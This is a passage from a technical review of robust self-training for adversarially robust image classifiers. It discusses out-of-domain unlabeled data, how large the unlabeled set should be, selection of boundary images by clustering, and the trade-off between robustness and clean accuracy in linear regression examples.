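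These Tiny Images had already passed a search-word filter and a 96% accurate classifier, so most of them should show the right classes. The remaining loss of 5.5 points could have two causes. The stability part of the robust error is averaged over images like those in the test set, so stability on differently composed pictures is only a substitute. A teacher trained on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images is also likely to mislabel more of the Tiny Images. The comparison does not show how much each contributes.

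As remedies in their larger experiments, Uesato and colleagues gave unlabeled images a lower weight and passed them through the network separately from labeled ones. Suppose, for example, that a feature averages 0 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the Tiny Images. In a joint batch with eight times as many Tiny Images, the average would be about 1.8, and batch normalisation would push the CIFAR-10 images far below zero. Separate passes centre both groups at zero, but the benefit in practice was small.

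### How far the classes may move

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, developed a theory for this case. Their model extends the Gaussian one. A random Gaussian vector passes through a fixed function ρ, which may be a neural network, to produce an image:

$$x = \rho(yz), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$$

The classifier computes features of the image and applies a linear rule to them. The two classes have average features μ₁ and μ₂ in the labeled images, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ in the unlabeled images. The teacher learns from the labeled images and assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabeled ones. The student learns only from the pseudo-labeled images. Its weights are half the difference between the average features of the two pseudo-labeled classes, and its threshold lies midway between those averages.

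The theory measures the shift by how far each class average has moved, relative to the distance between the shifted classes:

$$d_\nu = \frac{\max(m_1,\, m_2)}{D}, \qquad m_k = \|\mu_k-\tilde\mu_k\|, \qquad D = \|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|$$

The result requires d_ν to be below a constant that is at most 1/4. If the shifted classes are 8 units apart, for example, neither class average can have moved by more than 2 units. Under this condition, a fixed number of labels and roughly ε²√d·log d unlabeled images give a robust error of at most 1%. Apart from the logarithm, the number of unlabeled images grows with dimension at the same rate as for images from the original distribution. Because d_ν uses only the averages, the two distributions can have different shapes as long as extreme values are rare enough, which bounded pixel values guarantee for images.

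Deng and colleagues state that the worst-case robust error is at least 49% for shifts with d_ν of 1/2 or more. In their example, the shifted classes differ along a direction v perpendicular to μ. Suppose the task is to separate cats from dogs, but the unlabeled pictures differ only in whether they were taken by day or by night. The teacher then labels about half of each group as cats and half as dogs, so its pseudo-labels carry no information about which group a picture belongs to.

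The proof calculates the 49% on the shifted images, but the theorem is about the original ones. The proof also assumes many more labels than dimensions. The teacher then has an accurate estimate of μ and assigns pseudo-labels according to the noise along μ, so the student's weights also point along μ and the student can still classify the original images. The warning is more convincing when labels are scarce, because the student then gets no information about μ beyond the teacher's estimate, and the ten-label teacher in the earlier worked example had almost zero robust accuracy.

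Neither theorem applies between 1/4 and 1/2. Deng and colleagues also show that a large d_ν does not imply that the shifted images are harmful.

### When shifted images work better

Deng and colleagues also prove that unlabeled images from a shifted distribution can give a lower robust error than the same number from the original one. The explanation lies in the formula for the robust error of a linear classifier. With classes at μ and −μ, the classifier with the lowest robust error maximises

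$$\frac{\sum_j \left(\mu_j w_j - \epsilon |w_j|\right)}{\sigma\|w\|}$$

If every μ_j is larger than ε, the best weights are proportional to μ_j − ε, because an attacker can reduce every coordinate by ε. A student that averages images from the original distribution learns weights proportional to μ_j. If someone shifts the unlabeled classes towards each other by exactly ε in every coordinate, the same averaging gives the best weights.

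Suppose one coordinate in ten has μ_j = 1, the others have μ_j = 0.3, and ε is 0.25. The attack reduces the strong coordinates to 0.75 and the weak ones to 0.05, but weights proportional to μ_j still rely heavily on the weak ones. At a noise level where these weights give 97.7% robust accuracy, training on the shifted images raises it to 99.0%. Clean accuracy falls from 99.998% to 99.98%.

This advantage requires that the shift imitate the attack and that the coordinates differ in strength. An arbitrary change of style would not produce it. In the theorem's example, every coordinate of μ is 2ε and every coordinate of the shifted average is ε, so the two vectors point in the same direction and, with unlimited data, both students have the same robust error. The theorem remains true because it claims only that the shifted images are at least as good. Deng and colleagues found a lower error with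 the shifted images at every limit they tried in simulations that they describe as using this example. The parallel averages do not explain this result.

The result also requires a very large number of images. Moving the classes closer together weakens the signal, so a student needs more images to find the right direction. It needs about three times as many in the example with unequal coordinates and four times as many in the theorem's example. This increase doesn't matter under the theorem's condition, (1/d + 1/ñ)σ²/ε² → 0, because the number of images can grow without limit.

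Unlike the student in robust self-training, the one in this model averages the images instead of training against an attack, so the shift provides the robustness that adversarial training would otherwise provide. A student that minimised the robust loss could learn the weights μ_j − ε from images of the original distribution. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to prefer shifted images in practice.

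The example also has a d_ν of exactly 1/2, which is in the range where the worst-case error is supposedly at least 49%. So two shifts with the same d_ν can have opposite effects, depending on their direction.

### Shared features and small shifts

The same features may distinguish the classes in both the labeled and unlabeled images, even if the classes themselves are very different. Ears and eyes help distinguish breeds of cats and also breeds of dogs, though with different weights. Deng and colleagues propose using the unlabeled images only to find which m of the d features differ between classes. They select these features with a version of expectation-maximisation, then train the classifier on the labeled images using only those features. The number of labels needed grows with √m instead of √d. If 10 of 100 features matter, this reduces the number by a factor of about three. In a simulation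 of this case, the method had a lower robust error than ordinary self-training at every perturbation limit. Because it does not train on pseudo-labels, the teacher's labeling errors do not affect it.

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, allow for a small shift in the data by combining self-training with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst small change to the data distribution. For a mixture of two Gaussian classes, they prove better error bounds than labeled data alone would give, for both ordinary and robust losses. Their result needs the classes to form separate clusters, so that the unlabeled data contains information about the boundary.

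### Search-engine images and noisy digits

Deng and colleagues tested ordinary robust self-training on a collection they call Cheap-10. For each CIFAR-10 class, they wrote 50 search phrases, such as "Scottish Fold cat" and "Renault automobile", and downloaded about 1,000 images per phrase from Bing. They collected 500,000 images within hours and reduced them to 32 by 32 pixels.

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the class named in the search phrase for 68% of the Cheap-10 images. One trained on CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, did so for 75%. These percentages don't measure the accuracy of the pseudo-labels, because search results often show something other than the class searched for. Cheap-10 therefore probably contains irrelevant images as well as unfamiliar styles.

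A WRN-28-10 trained with Cheap-10 as the unlabeled data reached 58.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack with five random starts. Deng and colleagues compare this with 55.4% for TRADES and 57.4% for adversarial pre-training. Carmon and colleagues' student scored 62.5% with the same network size and attack settings, so Cheap-10 gave about half of the improvement over TRADES that the 500K set did. Some of the gap between the two students may come from training, because Deng and colleagues used a lower learning rate and much less momentum. Cheap-10 is still useful to anyone without a filtered collection, since it took only a few hours to download. It also clearly improved robust accuracy on CINIC-10, where the labeled set had 260,000 images.

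SVHN allowed a more controlled test. The teacher was more accurate on the extra digits (98.4%) than on the test set (96.8%), so Deng and colleagues created an artificial shift by adding Gaussian noise to the extra images at four strengths. They then trained a WRN-16-8 with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The extra images improved robust accuracy at every noise level, but by less as the noise increased.

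Certified accuracy also rose, both on CIFAR-10 with Cheap-10 and on SVHN with noise of standard deviation 0.15. The SVHN result tests only a mild shift, because certification training already adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The combined standard deviation is about 0.29, so the student saw images only slightly noisier than usual.

### A changed class balance

In theory, it does little harm if the unlabeled data has a different class balance from the labeled data. Deng and colleagues assume that the labeled classes are equally common, but their upper bound holds for any unlabeled mixture in which neither class is too rare. Their student model averages each pseudo-class separately, so a class with ten times as many images does not get ten times the weight.

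Carmon and colleagues instead consider classes that are unequal everywhere, including in the test set. Their upper bounds stay the same. The lower bound on the error with too few labels changes from ½(1 − 1/d) to p(1 − 1/d), where p is the share of the smaller class, because a classifier can always guess the larger one.

Neural networks learn the class proportions along with the appearance of each class. Suppose the pseudo-labels are all correct but dogs outnumber deer by 20 to 1, as in the images that Uesato and colleagues found by search word. If a blurry picture is equally likely to be a dog or a deer in CIFAR-10, a network trained on these images would give it a 95% probability of being a dog. If half of each batch consists of labeled CIFAR-10 images, which are balanced, this probability falls to about 83%. The bias barely affects predictions on clear pictures, but it moves the decision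 boundary towards the deer, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to turn a deer into a dog.

Both groups prevented this by balancing the classes, as far as a classifier's predictions allowed.

### Irrelevant images without pseudo-labels

If an image shows none of the classes, a target that favours no class is more accurate than any pseudo-label. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, train on irrelevant images in this way. For K classes, the loss for such an image is

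$$L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta,\tilde x) = -\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(k\mid\tilde x)$$

The loss is lowest when the network gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Its gradient with respect to the raw score of class k is p_k − 1/K, where p_k is the predicted probability of that class, so training lowers the score of any class with a probability above 1/K.

The uniform target is meant to weaken features that are only loosely connected with the classes. If many frogs in the labeled set sit on green backgrounds, a network may treat green as evidence for "frog", which gives an attacker an easy feature to manipulate. A teapot on a green tablecloth would probably get the pseudo-label "frog", and training on it would strengthen the mistake. With the uniform target, the network instead learns from the same picture that green alone is not evidence for any class.

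Lee and colleagues report improvements in both ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part of ImageNet. They conclude that even images with little apparent connection to the task share undesirable features with it. Their method uses extra data differently from robust self-training, but the two can be combined by giving pseudo-labels to relevant images and uniform targets to irrelevant ones.

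The combination still needs a reliable way to tell the two groups apart. Assigning a uniform target to an image of a real frog trains the network to be less confident about frogs, and many such targets could lead to a collapse like the one Uesato and colleagues observed with online targets. An eleventh class like the one in Carmon and colleagues' selecting classifier could help, but it would have to be used to find images that almost certainly show none of the ten classes, instead of images that probably show one.

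### Contamination and clean accuracy

Much of the research on contaminated unlabeled data measures only clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues cite earlier work in which several semi-supervised methods did worse with too many irrelevant images than with labeled images alone.

The experiments in *C-Score* are a recent example. They use just 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images, 50,000 unlabeled ones from the same dataset and up to 50,000 from elsewhere. The number of relevant images stays the same throughout, which avoids the ambiguity in Carmon and colleagues' mixtures. The network is a WRN-28-2. FixMatch uses a fixed confidence threshold, while FlexMatch, a related method, adapts the threshold to each class. These are the average clean accuracies over five runs when half of the unlabeled images are contamination:

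| Added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| STL-10, photographs similar to CIFAR-10's | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN | 70.5% | 69.4% |

Unlabeled images that resembled the task's images hurt performance the most. Images of house numbers barely affected FixMatch but lowered FlexMatch's score by almost ten points, so dissimilar images can also do harm. Individual runs varied by several points, so the smallest differences are uncertain.

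The paper attributes the milder effect of dissimilar images to the confidence threshold, but its measurements for FixMatch don't support this well. CIFAR-100 images passed the threshold about 2% as often as relevant images, and SVHN images about 3% as often, yet only the CIFAR-100 images clearly lowered accuracy. The effect on accuracy may depend more on what the network learns from the few images that pass than on how many pass.

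*C-Score* also proposes measures of damage that clean accuracy does not reveal, such as how unevenly the predictions on unlabeled images are spread over the classes. With SVHN contamination, FixMatch's predictions were about as uneven as if they all fell into six of the ten classes, compared with almost nine without contamination. This may be less serious than it seems, because half of the images were digits, and a network that puts most digits into a few classes will have uneven predictions even if it still classifies animals and vehicles correctly.

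In robust self-training, the teacher finishes training before it is given any unlabeled images, so mislabeling an irrelevant image cannot make later pseudo-labels worse. In FixMatch and FlexMatch, the network learns from its own current predictions, so mistakes can reinforce themselves. But the standard recipe for robust self-training lacks the confidence threshold that those methods use, so the student trains on every irrelevant image in the set, and wrong pseudo-labels count as much as correct ones.

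## How many images to add, and which ones

The student model in robust self-training learns from every image in the unlabeled set, so whoever builds the set has to decide how many images to include. More images add variety, but 80M-TI has a limited number of images that show one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and each further image is less likely to be one of them. Three groups varied the size of the set on CIFAR-10. Two got better results with half a million images than with fewer, and the third got much worse results.

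### Three experiments on set size

Carmon and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on each of three random subsets of the 500K set, containing 40,000, 100,000 and 240,000 images. A random subset is as relevant as the full set, so this experiment varies only the number of images. Uesato and colleagues trained a WRN-34-8 with UAT++, and Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training on pseudo-labels. Both groups took the highest-scoring images of each class, so their larger sets also contain less typical images.

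| Images added | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% (TRADES) | 52.58% (TRADES) | 50.80% |
| 40,000 | Below 55.4% | | |
| 100,000 | About 59% | 52.64% | |
| 200,000 | | 53.35% | 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 62.5% | 48.99% | 59.12% |
| 1 million | | | 58.89% |

Each column uses a different attack, so only differences within a column are meaningful. From left to right, the attacks are tuned PGD, MultiTargeted, and AutoAttack's PGD variants combined with MultiTargeted.

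### Diminishing returns

Gowal and colleagues found that the first 200,000 images added 6.5 points, the next 300,000 added 1.8, and another 500,000 took away 0.23. They describe the last step as harmful, but the drop is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so the benefit seems to level off after 500,000 images.

In the Gaussian model, a set of ñ images, of which a fraction α is relevant, is as useful as α²ñ relevant images. If 92% of the first half million images are relevant, this formula suggests that adding another half million does no harm as long as at least 38% of them are relevant.

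Carmon and colleagues got about half of their seven-point gain over the published TRADES model from the first 100,000 images. Measured from their own early-stopped network, which scored 54.1% without extra images, the share is nearly 60%. They thought the benefit probably levels off at around 500,000 images for their network and computing budget. They did not try a million, because 80M-TI had few relevant images left and a larger set might also need longer training and a larger network.

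They also warned against extrapolating, because they had used the same training settings for every set size. With 40,000 extra images, the student did worse than the TRADES model. They saw no overfitting and suspected that the settings did not suit such a small set. Results from their noise-trained networks support this. For those networks, they adjusted the number of updates to the size of the set, and accuracy rose at every step, including the first. The 40,000 images may still have helped the student, since the same settings gave only 50.8% with no extra images.

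### Why half a million images hurt in one experiment

Uesato and colleagues' network, trained with the 500,000 extra images in 80m@500K, scored 3.6 points below the TRADES model, which used no extra images. They attribute this to a larger share of out-of-distribution images. Less relevant images probably contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole cause. When Carmon and colleagues added half a million random web pictures, the pictures barely helped adversarial training but did not harm it. The images in 80m@500K had passed both a search-word filter and a classifier, so they should have been far more relevant than random ones.

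Uesato and colleagues added copies to classes that had too few images. This repetition is a weak explanation because their training repeated every image hundreds of times anyway. They used at least 22,000 updates with 4,096 unlabeled images each, or about 90 million in total, counting repeats. Each image in the set of 200,000 therefore came up about 450 times. In the set of 500,000, an image came up about 180 times, or 360 if it was included twice.

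The weights cannot explain the disagreement either. In all three experiments, the labeled and the unlabeled images contributed equally to the loss.

Underfitting is harder to dismiss. Uesato and colleagues observed low robust accuracy even on the training images when they used their larger sets. The drop in their clean accuracy, from 85.85% with 200,000 images to 78.34% with 500,000, also suggests underfitting. Clean accuracy stayed at about 91% in all of Gowal and colleagues' runs. A WRN-34-8 has roughly 30 million parameters and a WRN-28-10 has 36 million, but size alone is not the problem, because even a much smaller ResNet-18 did better with the whole 500K set than with a fifth of it in a later experiment. The UAT++ loss may have made underfitting worse, because it limits how closely the network fits its training images. The learning-rate schedule could also have contributed, since a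 different schedule changed robust accuracy by about three points in another comparison by Uesato and colleagues.

The evidence therefore rules out the weights as the cause of the drop and makes repetition unlikely, but it doesn't show whether less relevant images or underfitting was responsible. Uesato and colleagues trained their deeper networks only on the 200,000-image set. If a WRN-106-8 had gained from the larger set, underfitting would have been the better explanation. Training RST on 80m@500K, or UAT++ on the 500K set, would have shown whether the images or the training method caused the drop, but neither group ran either experiment.

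### Confident images and boundary images

Both groups ranked images by a classifier's confidence and kept the highest-ranked ones, which gives clean pseudo-labels. If the teacher is 99% sure that a picture shows a truck, the label is probably right, but it may well be wrong if the teacher gives a delivery van a 55% chance of being a truck and a 45% chance of being a car.

The student may nevertheless learn more from the van. Once a network has learned what trucks look like, a small perturbation can hardly change its prediction for a typical truck, so that image adds little to the loss. The van lies close to the decision boundary, where the network's prediction switches from one class to another. Attacks succeed on such images because a tiny change can push them across the boundary.

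In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, accepted for the SaTML conference in 2026, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang tested whether a small set of boundary images can replace a much larger set. They selected from the 500K set, which already contains only the most confident 1 in 130 of the candidates from 80M-TI. Their boundary images are therefore the least clear-cut of those that a classifier was sure about, so the experiments do not directly compare the two principles. Selecting boundary images directly from 80M-TI would probably bring in many images that belong to none of the target classes, such as teapots.

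### Three ways to find boundary images

All three methods rely on the standard teacher. The user chooses what fraction α of the unlabeled images to keep and what share β of these should be boundary images. With α = 20% and β = 0.4, for example, a method reduces the 500K set to 100,000 images, 40,000 chosen because they are near the boundary and 60,000 drawn at random from the rest. Ghosh and colleagues rejected a more direct way to find vulnerable images, attacking every one, because it would use up much of the computation they wanted to save.

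The simplest method selects the images on which the teacher is least confident. It is fast, but neural networks are often overconfident, and the selected images include noisy ones unlike anything in the training set.

The other two methods use the teacher's features, the list of numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each image. K-means clustering divides these feature vectors into k groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The method then measures the distances d₁ and d₂ from each image to its nearest and second-nearest centre, and selects the images with the smallest difference:

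$$\Delta d = |d_1 - d_2|$$

Suppose that the two nearest centres, one among the trucks and one among the cars, are 8 units apart, and that three images have these distances:

| Image | d₁ | d₂ | Δd | Distance to the border between the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck | 2.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.81 |
| Delivery van | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Teapot | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

The method selects the teapot first, then the van, and leaves out the truck. The last column gives each image's distance to the plane halfway between the two centres, which is (d₂² − d₁²) / 2D for centres a distance D apart. By this measure, the van is closer to the plane than the teapot is. The k-means rule uses the difference d₂ − d₁ instead, which favours images far from both centres, so it does not fully protect against outliers.

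A Gaussian mixture describes each cluster by a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre μ, covariance Σ and share π of the images, so clusters can be stretched or differ in size. The probability that an image with features z belongs to cluster j is

$$p_j(z) = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i\,\mathcal N(z \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i)}$$

The method selects the images with the smallest difference between their two highest probabilities. An image with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.46 is selected before one with 0.90 and 0.08. Real clusters are not exactly Gaussian, and Ghosh and colleagues' plots of the selected images show that this method chose from a broader region than k-means did.

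Neither clustering method uses the class labels, so a border between clusters may not be a border between classes. It could separate two kinds of dog, for example, though this is less likely because the features come from a network trained to distinguish the classes. Even where the border does separate classes, it reflects the non-robust teacher's decision boundary, and the student's may be elsewhere.

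### Why some images away from the boundary are kept

Ghosh and colleagues report that adding only boundary images leads to overfitting. Most test images are not borderline cases, and a student trained on too many vans and too few ordinary trucks learns a distorted version of both classes. The labels of boundary images are presumably also the least reliable.

The best β was 0.4 when they kept 200,000 of a million generated CIFAR-10 images, and 0.6 when they kept 53,000 of SVHN's extra images. They conclude that larger additions need a smaller share of boundary images, but the makeup of the batches may also explain the difference. Extra images filled 70% of each batch on CIFAR-10 and 50% on SVHN, so the deliberately chosen boundary images made up 28% and 30% of each batch, respectively. The best share per batch may therefore be roughly constant, although two cases are too few to establish this.

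With β held fixed, robust accuracy first improved as more selected images were added, then got worse, and recovered once the set was large enough. Ghosh and colleagues list the resulting need for careful tuning as a limitation.

### Results on the 500K set and SVHN

On CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES. They defined an epoch as 50,000 processed images, regardless of the size of the training set, so every epoch took the same time.

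| Extra images | Selection | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4% | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 50,000 | Random | 56.0% | 52.4% | 14.3 |
| 50,000 | K-means | 58.2% | 55.3% | 14.8 |
| 100,000 | Random | 57.5% | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| 100,000 | Lowest confidence | 57.9% | 54.5% | 14.7 |
| 100,000 | Gaussian mixture | 58.2% | 55.5% | 14.9 |
| 100,000 | K-means | 60.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 |
| 500,000 | All, 100 epochs | 60.6% | 57.6% | About 14.3 |
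| 500,000 | All, 200 epochs | 62.5% | 58.6% | 28.5 |

Choosing 100,000 images by k-means gave 3.6 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack than choosing them at random, and kept about nine tenths of the gain from adding the whole set. Choosing low-confidence images was barely better than choosing at random. With 50,000 images, k-means still did best but kept only about two thirds of the gain.

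The advantage of k-means over random selection may be smaller than it looks. Carmon and colleagues' student model scored about 59% under PGD with 100,000 random images from the same set, 1.5 points more than the random selection here, probably because it trained for twice as long. The advantage was also smaller with a ResNet-18. Selecting 100,000 images with k-means gave 54.0% under PGD, compared with 53.1% for random selection and 54.7% for the whole set.

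SVHN gave a better result. These networks are WRN-16-8s, tested at a limit of about 4/255:

| Extra images | Selection | PGD | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.6% | 68.3% | 2.6 |
| 53,000 | Random | 82.0% | 73.0% | 3.3 |
| 53,000 | K-means | 86.3% | 75.2% | 3.9 |
| 531,000 | All | 86.0% | 75.3% | 8.4 |

Adding a tenth of the unlabeled images worked as well as adding all of them. SVHN's extra digits are mostly easy, so many of them probably add little to what the model learns from the labeled images, and there is more to gain from selecting the hard ones. Wrong labels on the hard digits were not a problem, since the k-means selection scored 86.3% under PGD with both pseudo-labels and true labels.

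### What the selection saves

Ghosh and colleagues report similar robustness with 5 to 10 times fewer unlabeled images. Total running time fell by a factor of 3 to 4 with generated images, where they trained on the full set for 400 epochs, but only by about half with the 500K set and SVHN's extra images.

Anyone who already has the 500K set can save the same amount of time without selecting images, by stopping training early. After 100 epochs, the network trained on all 500,000 images had almost the same robust accuracy as the one trained on the selected 100,000, with differences of 0.1 and 0.2 points, and it needed no time for clustering. Selection does reduce the number of images to store.

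This depends on the learning-rate schedule. The comparison above cuts the rate sharply at epochs 75 and 90, so the network has settled by epoch 100. With a cosine schedule, the full set gave only 50.4% under AutoAttack at epoch 100, but 59.8% at epoch 200, the best result of all. The epoch-100 result is not a fair test of short training, because a cosine schedule planned for 200 epochs still has half its initial learning rate at that point. A cosine schedule planned for 100 epochs would have been a better comparison.

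Selection had a clearer benefit for generated images. After 100 epochs, training with 200,000 images chosen by k-means gave 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.9% for the full million. Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned a diffusion model to generate boundary images directly, which reduced the total time, including generation, from 61.0 hours to 15.7.

### Other tasks and fewer labels

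Ghosh and colleagues also tried the k-means method on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with 852 labeled images from one collection and 5,910 unlabeled ones from another. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the unlabeled images, 56% with a tenth chosen by k-means, and 58% with all of them. Guessing would be right half of the time, and the test set has only about 170 images, so a difference of three points is about five patients.

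A poor teacher could harm both the pseudo-labels and the selection, which relies on the teacher's features. In a test with 50,000 selected images, the student's robust accuracy under PGD was 58.2% with all the CIFAR-10 labels and 39.8% with only 1% of them. Replacing the teacher with CLIP, which was 86.8% accurate without using the labels, changed these figures to 57.4% and 40.5%. CLIP's accuracy was the same in both cases, so most of the gap between them must come from the number of labeled images in the student's own training set.

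### Related work on labeled images

Other recent work applies similar ideas to labeled images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, keep all the images but attack only a quarter of each batch. They favour images with a small margin between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong one. The remaining images contribute only their ordinary loss.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained by attacking only the quarter of images with the smallest margins reached 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 30.23% when the quarter was random and 38.02% when every image was attacked. Choosing images whose gradients point in the same direction as the batch average gave only 32.19%. The large gap between small-margin and random images supports choosing images near the decision boundary, though this test used human-checked labels rather than pseudo-labels.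 The 38.02% baseline is also low for full adversarial training, so the method may not match a well-tuned one. Attacking a quarter as many images cut training time only from 256 minutes to 199.

*Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (Schmidt, Dhungel et al., 2025) aims to reduce the computation needed to decide which images to drop. Most pruning methods first train on the whole dataset to measure how useful each image is, so they save computation only if someone trains again. This method instead trains on a random subset, usually a fifth of the data, and estimates the other images' scores from their nearest neighbours in the network's feature space or with a small graph neural network. In adversarial training, it worked better than random pruning, both when removing a quarter of CIFAR-10 and when removing half of a set of two million synthetic images.

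Their experiments with ordinary training also show that preferring difficult images is risky. One of their scores ranks images by how much the network's prediction for the true class varies during training. When they removed more than half of the data, keeping the images with the highest scores was worse than keeping random ones. The risk is smaller in robust self-training, because the student always has the original labeled images too, which include plenty of ordinary trucks.

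## Effect on accuracy for unperturbed images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for their ordinary network. Yet both networks classified every unperturbed training image correctly, and the adversarially trained one also classified the perturbed training images correctly. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) concluded that accuracy falls because the network fails to generalise from limited data.

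Earlier explanations for the drop in accuracy implied that more data would not help. One was that perturbations can change an image's true class, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Another was that such a classifier exists but may not be among the available ones if those are too simple. Raghunathan and colleagues doubted that either explanation applies to photographs, because people still recognise the perturbed images, and a network that fits every perturbed training image is unlikely to be too simple.

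### How a correct example can make a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, analysed the problem in linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts the number xᵀθ. The targets contain no noise, so each one equals xᵀθ* for some true weights θ*. There are fewer training points than weights, so many models fit the points perfectly, and training picks the one whose weights have the smallest Euclidean norm. The standard error is the mean squared error on unperturbed inputs:

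$$L_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb E\big[(x^\top\theta - x^\top\theta^*)^2\big] = (\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb E[xx^\top]$$

A wrong weight therefore matters more if the input it multiplies is usually large.

Putting numbers into their three-dimensional example shows how harm can arise. Suppose that θ* = (2, 0, 2) and that the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 2. Standard training finds the weights (0, 0, 2). An attacker can change the point to (1, 1, 0), whose true target is also 2, so training adds it with the correct target. The first two weights must now sum to 2, and the solution with the smallest norm splits this equally, giving (1, 1, 2). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is off by 1.

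If the first input has a mean square of 1 and the second a mean square of 10, the standard error rises from 4 to 11. If both have a mean square of 1, it falls from 4 to 2.

Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the general case:

$$E_{\text{after}} = E_{\text{before}} - v^\top\Sigma v - 2\,v^\top\Sigma w$$

Here E_before and E_after are the standard errors without and with the extra points, v is the part of θ* that only the extra points determine, and w is the part that no training point determines. The term vᵀΣv is never negative and measures the benefit of the new information. The product vᵀΣw can be negative, because fitting v may increase the error that w contributes. In the example, v = (1, 1, 0) and w = (1, −1, 0), so the error becomes 4 − 11 + 18 = 11. Extra points never increase the standard error if Σ is the identity matrix, or if the training points together determine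 all the weights.

The same effect occurs when a curve is fitted to a staircase. The true function rounds its input down, so it equals 3 at both 3 and 3.4. Nearly all the data lie at whole numbers, where a straight line fits perfectly, and an attacker can move each point slightly to the right. The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, and training picks the least curved one that fits.

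Suppose the steps run from 0 to 9 but the training points cover only 0 to 4. Standard training fits the straight line, which is also correct at 9. Training on the perturbed points forces the curve to be flat just after 4, and the least curved continuation stays flat, so it predicts 4 at 9, a squared error of 25. For one version of this problem, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the ratio between the two models' errors grows at least with the square of the number of steps.

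In 2019, researchers simulated a noisy staircase and found that robust training gave a higher error than standard training when there were few training points and a lower error when there were many. When they replaced the staircase with a flat line, so that the robust function was also the simple one, robust training lowered the error at every sample size. It also lowered the test error on unperturbed MNIST images.

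### Staying close to the teacher

The staircase problem goes away once the training points cover all the steps, and the extra points don't need human labels. The standard model is already right at whole numbers, so it can label them. In linear regression, robust self-training takes this form:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{rst}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb E\big[(x^\top\hat\theta_{\text{std}} - x^\top\theta)^2\big]$$

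subject to two constraints. The student must fit every labeled point exactly, and its prediction must stay constant under every allowed perturbation of every input. Among all the models that do this, robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on unperturbed inputs are closest to the teacher's. The unlabeled data are needed to calculate the average in this formula and to apply the constancy constraint beyond the labeled points.

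In the three-dimensional example, the first two weights still have to sum to 2, but the student now minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² instead of θ₁² + θ₂². It puts most of the sum on the first weight, where a difference from the teacher changes the predictions least:

| Model | Weights | Standard error | Constant under the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | No |
| Trained with the perturbed point | (1, 1, 2) | 11 | Yes |
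| Robust self-training | (1.82, 0.18, 2) | 0.36 | Yes |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this always works in their setting:

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}), \qquad L_{\text{rob}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}) = L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

The student is at least as accurate as its teacher on unperturbed inputs, and an attack does not increase its error at all.

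The inequality holds because the training objective and the standard error use the same measure of distance, weighted by Σ. The objective is the squared distance from the student to the teacher, and the standard error is the squared distance from the student to the truth. The models that satisfy the constraints form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, and θ* belongs to it. The student is the point in this set nearest to the teacher, so Pythagoras's theorem applies:

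$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \|\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}\|_\Sigma^2 + \|\hat\theta_{\text{rst}}-\theta^*\|_\Sigma^2$$

In the example, 4 = 3.64 + 0.36. The published proof derives the inequality from Cauchy-Schwarz, but the geometry is the same. This geometry also shows that any departure from the teacher's predictions lowers the student's error by an equal amount.

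The theorem assumes that the true function is linear, that the labels have no noise, that the teacher fits every label, and that perturbations never change the correct answer. It also assumes unlimited unlabeled data from the test distribution and a student that satisfies the constraints exactly. Of these assumptions, only the teacher's perfect fit clearly holds for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

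### Small perturbations and rotations on CIFAR-10

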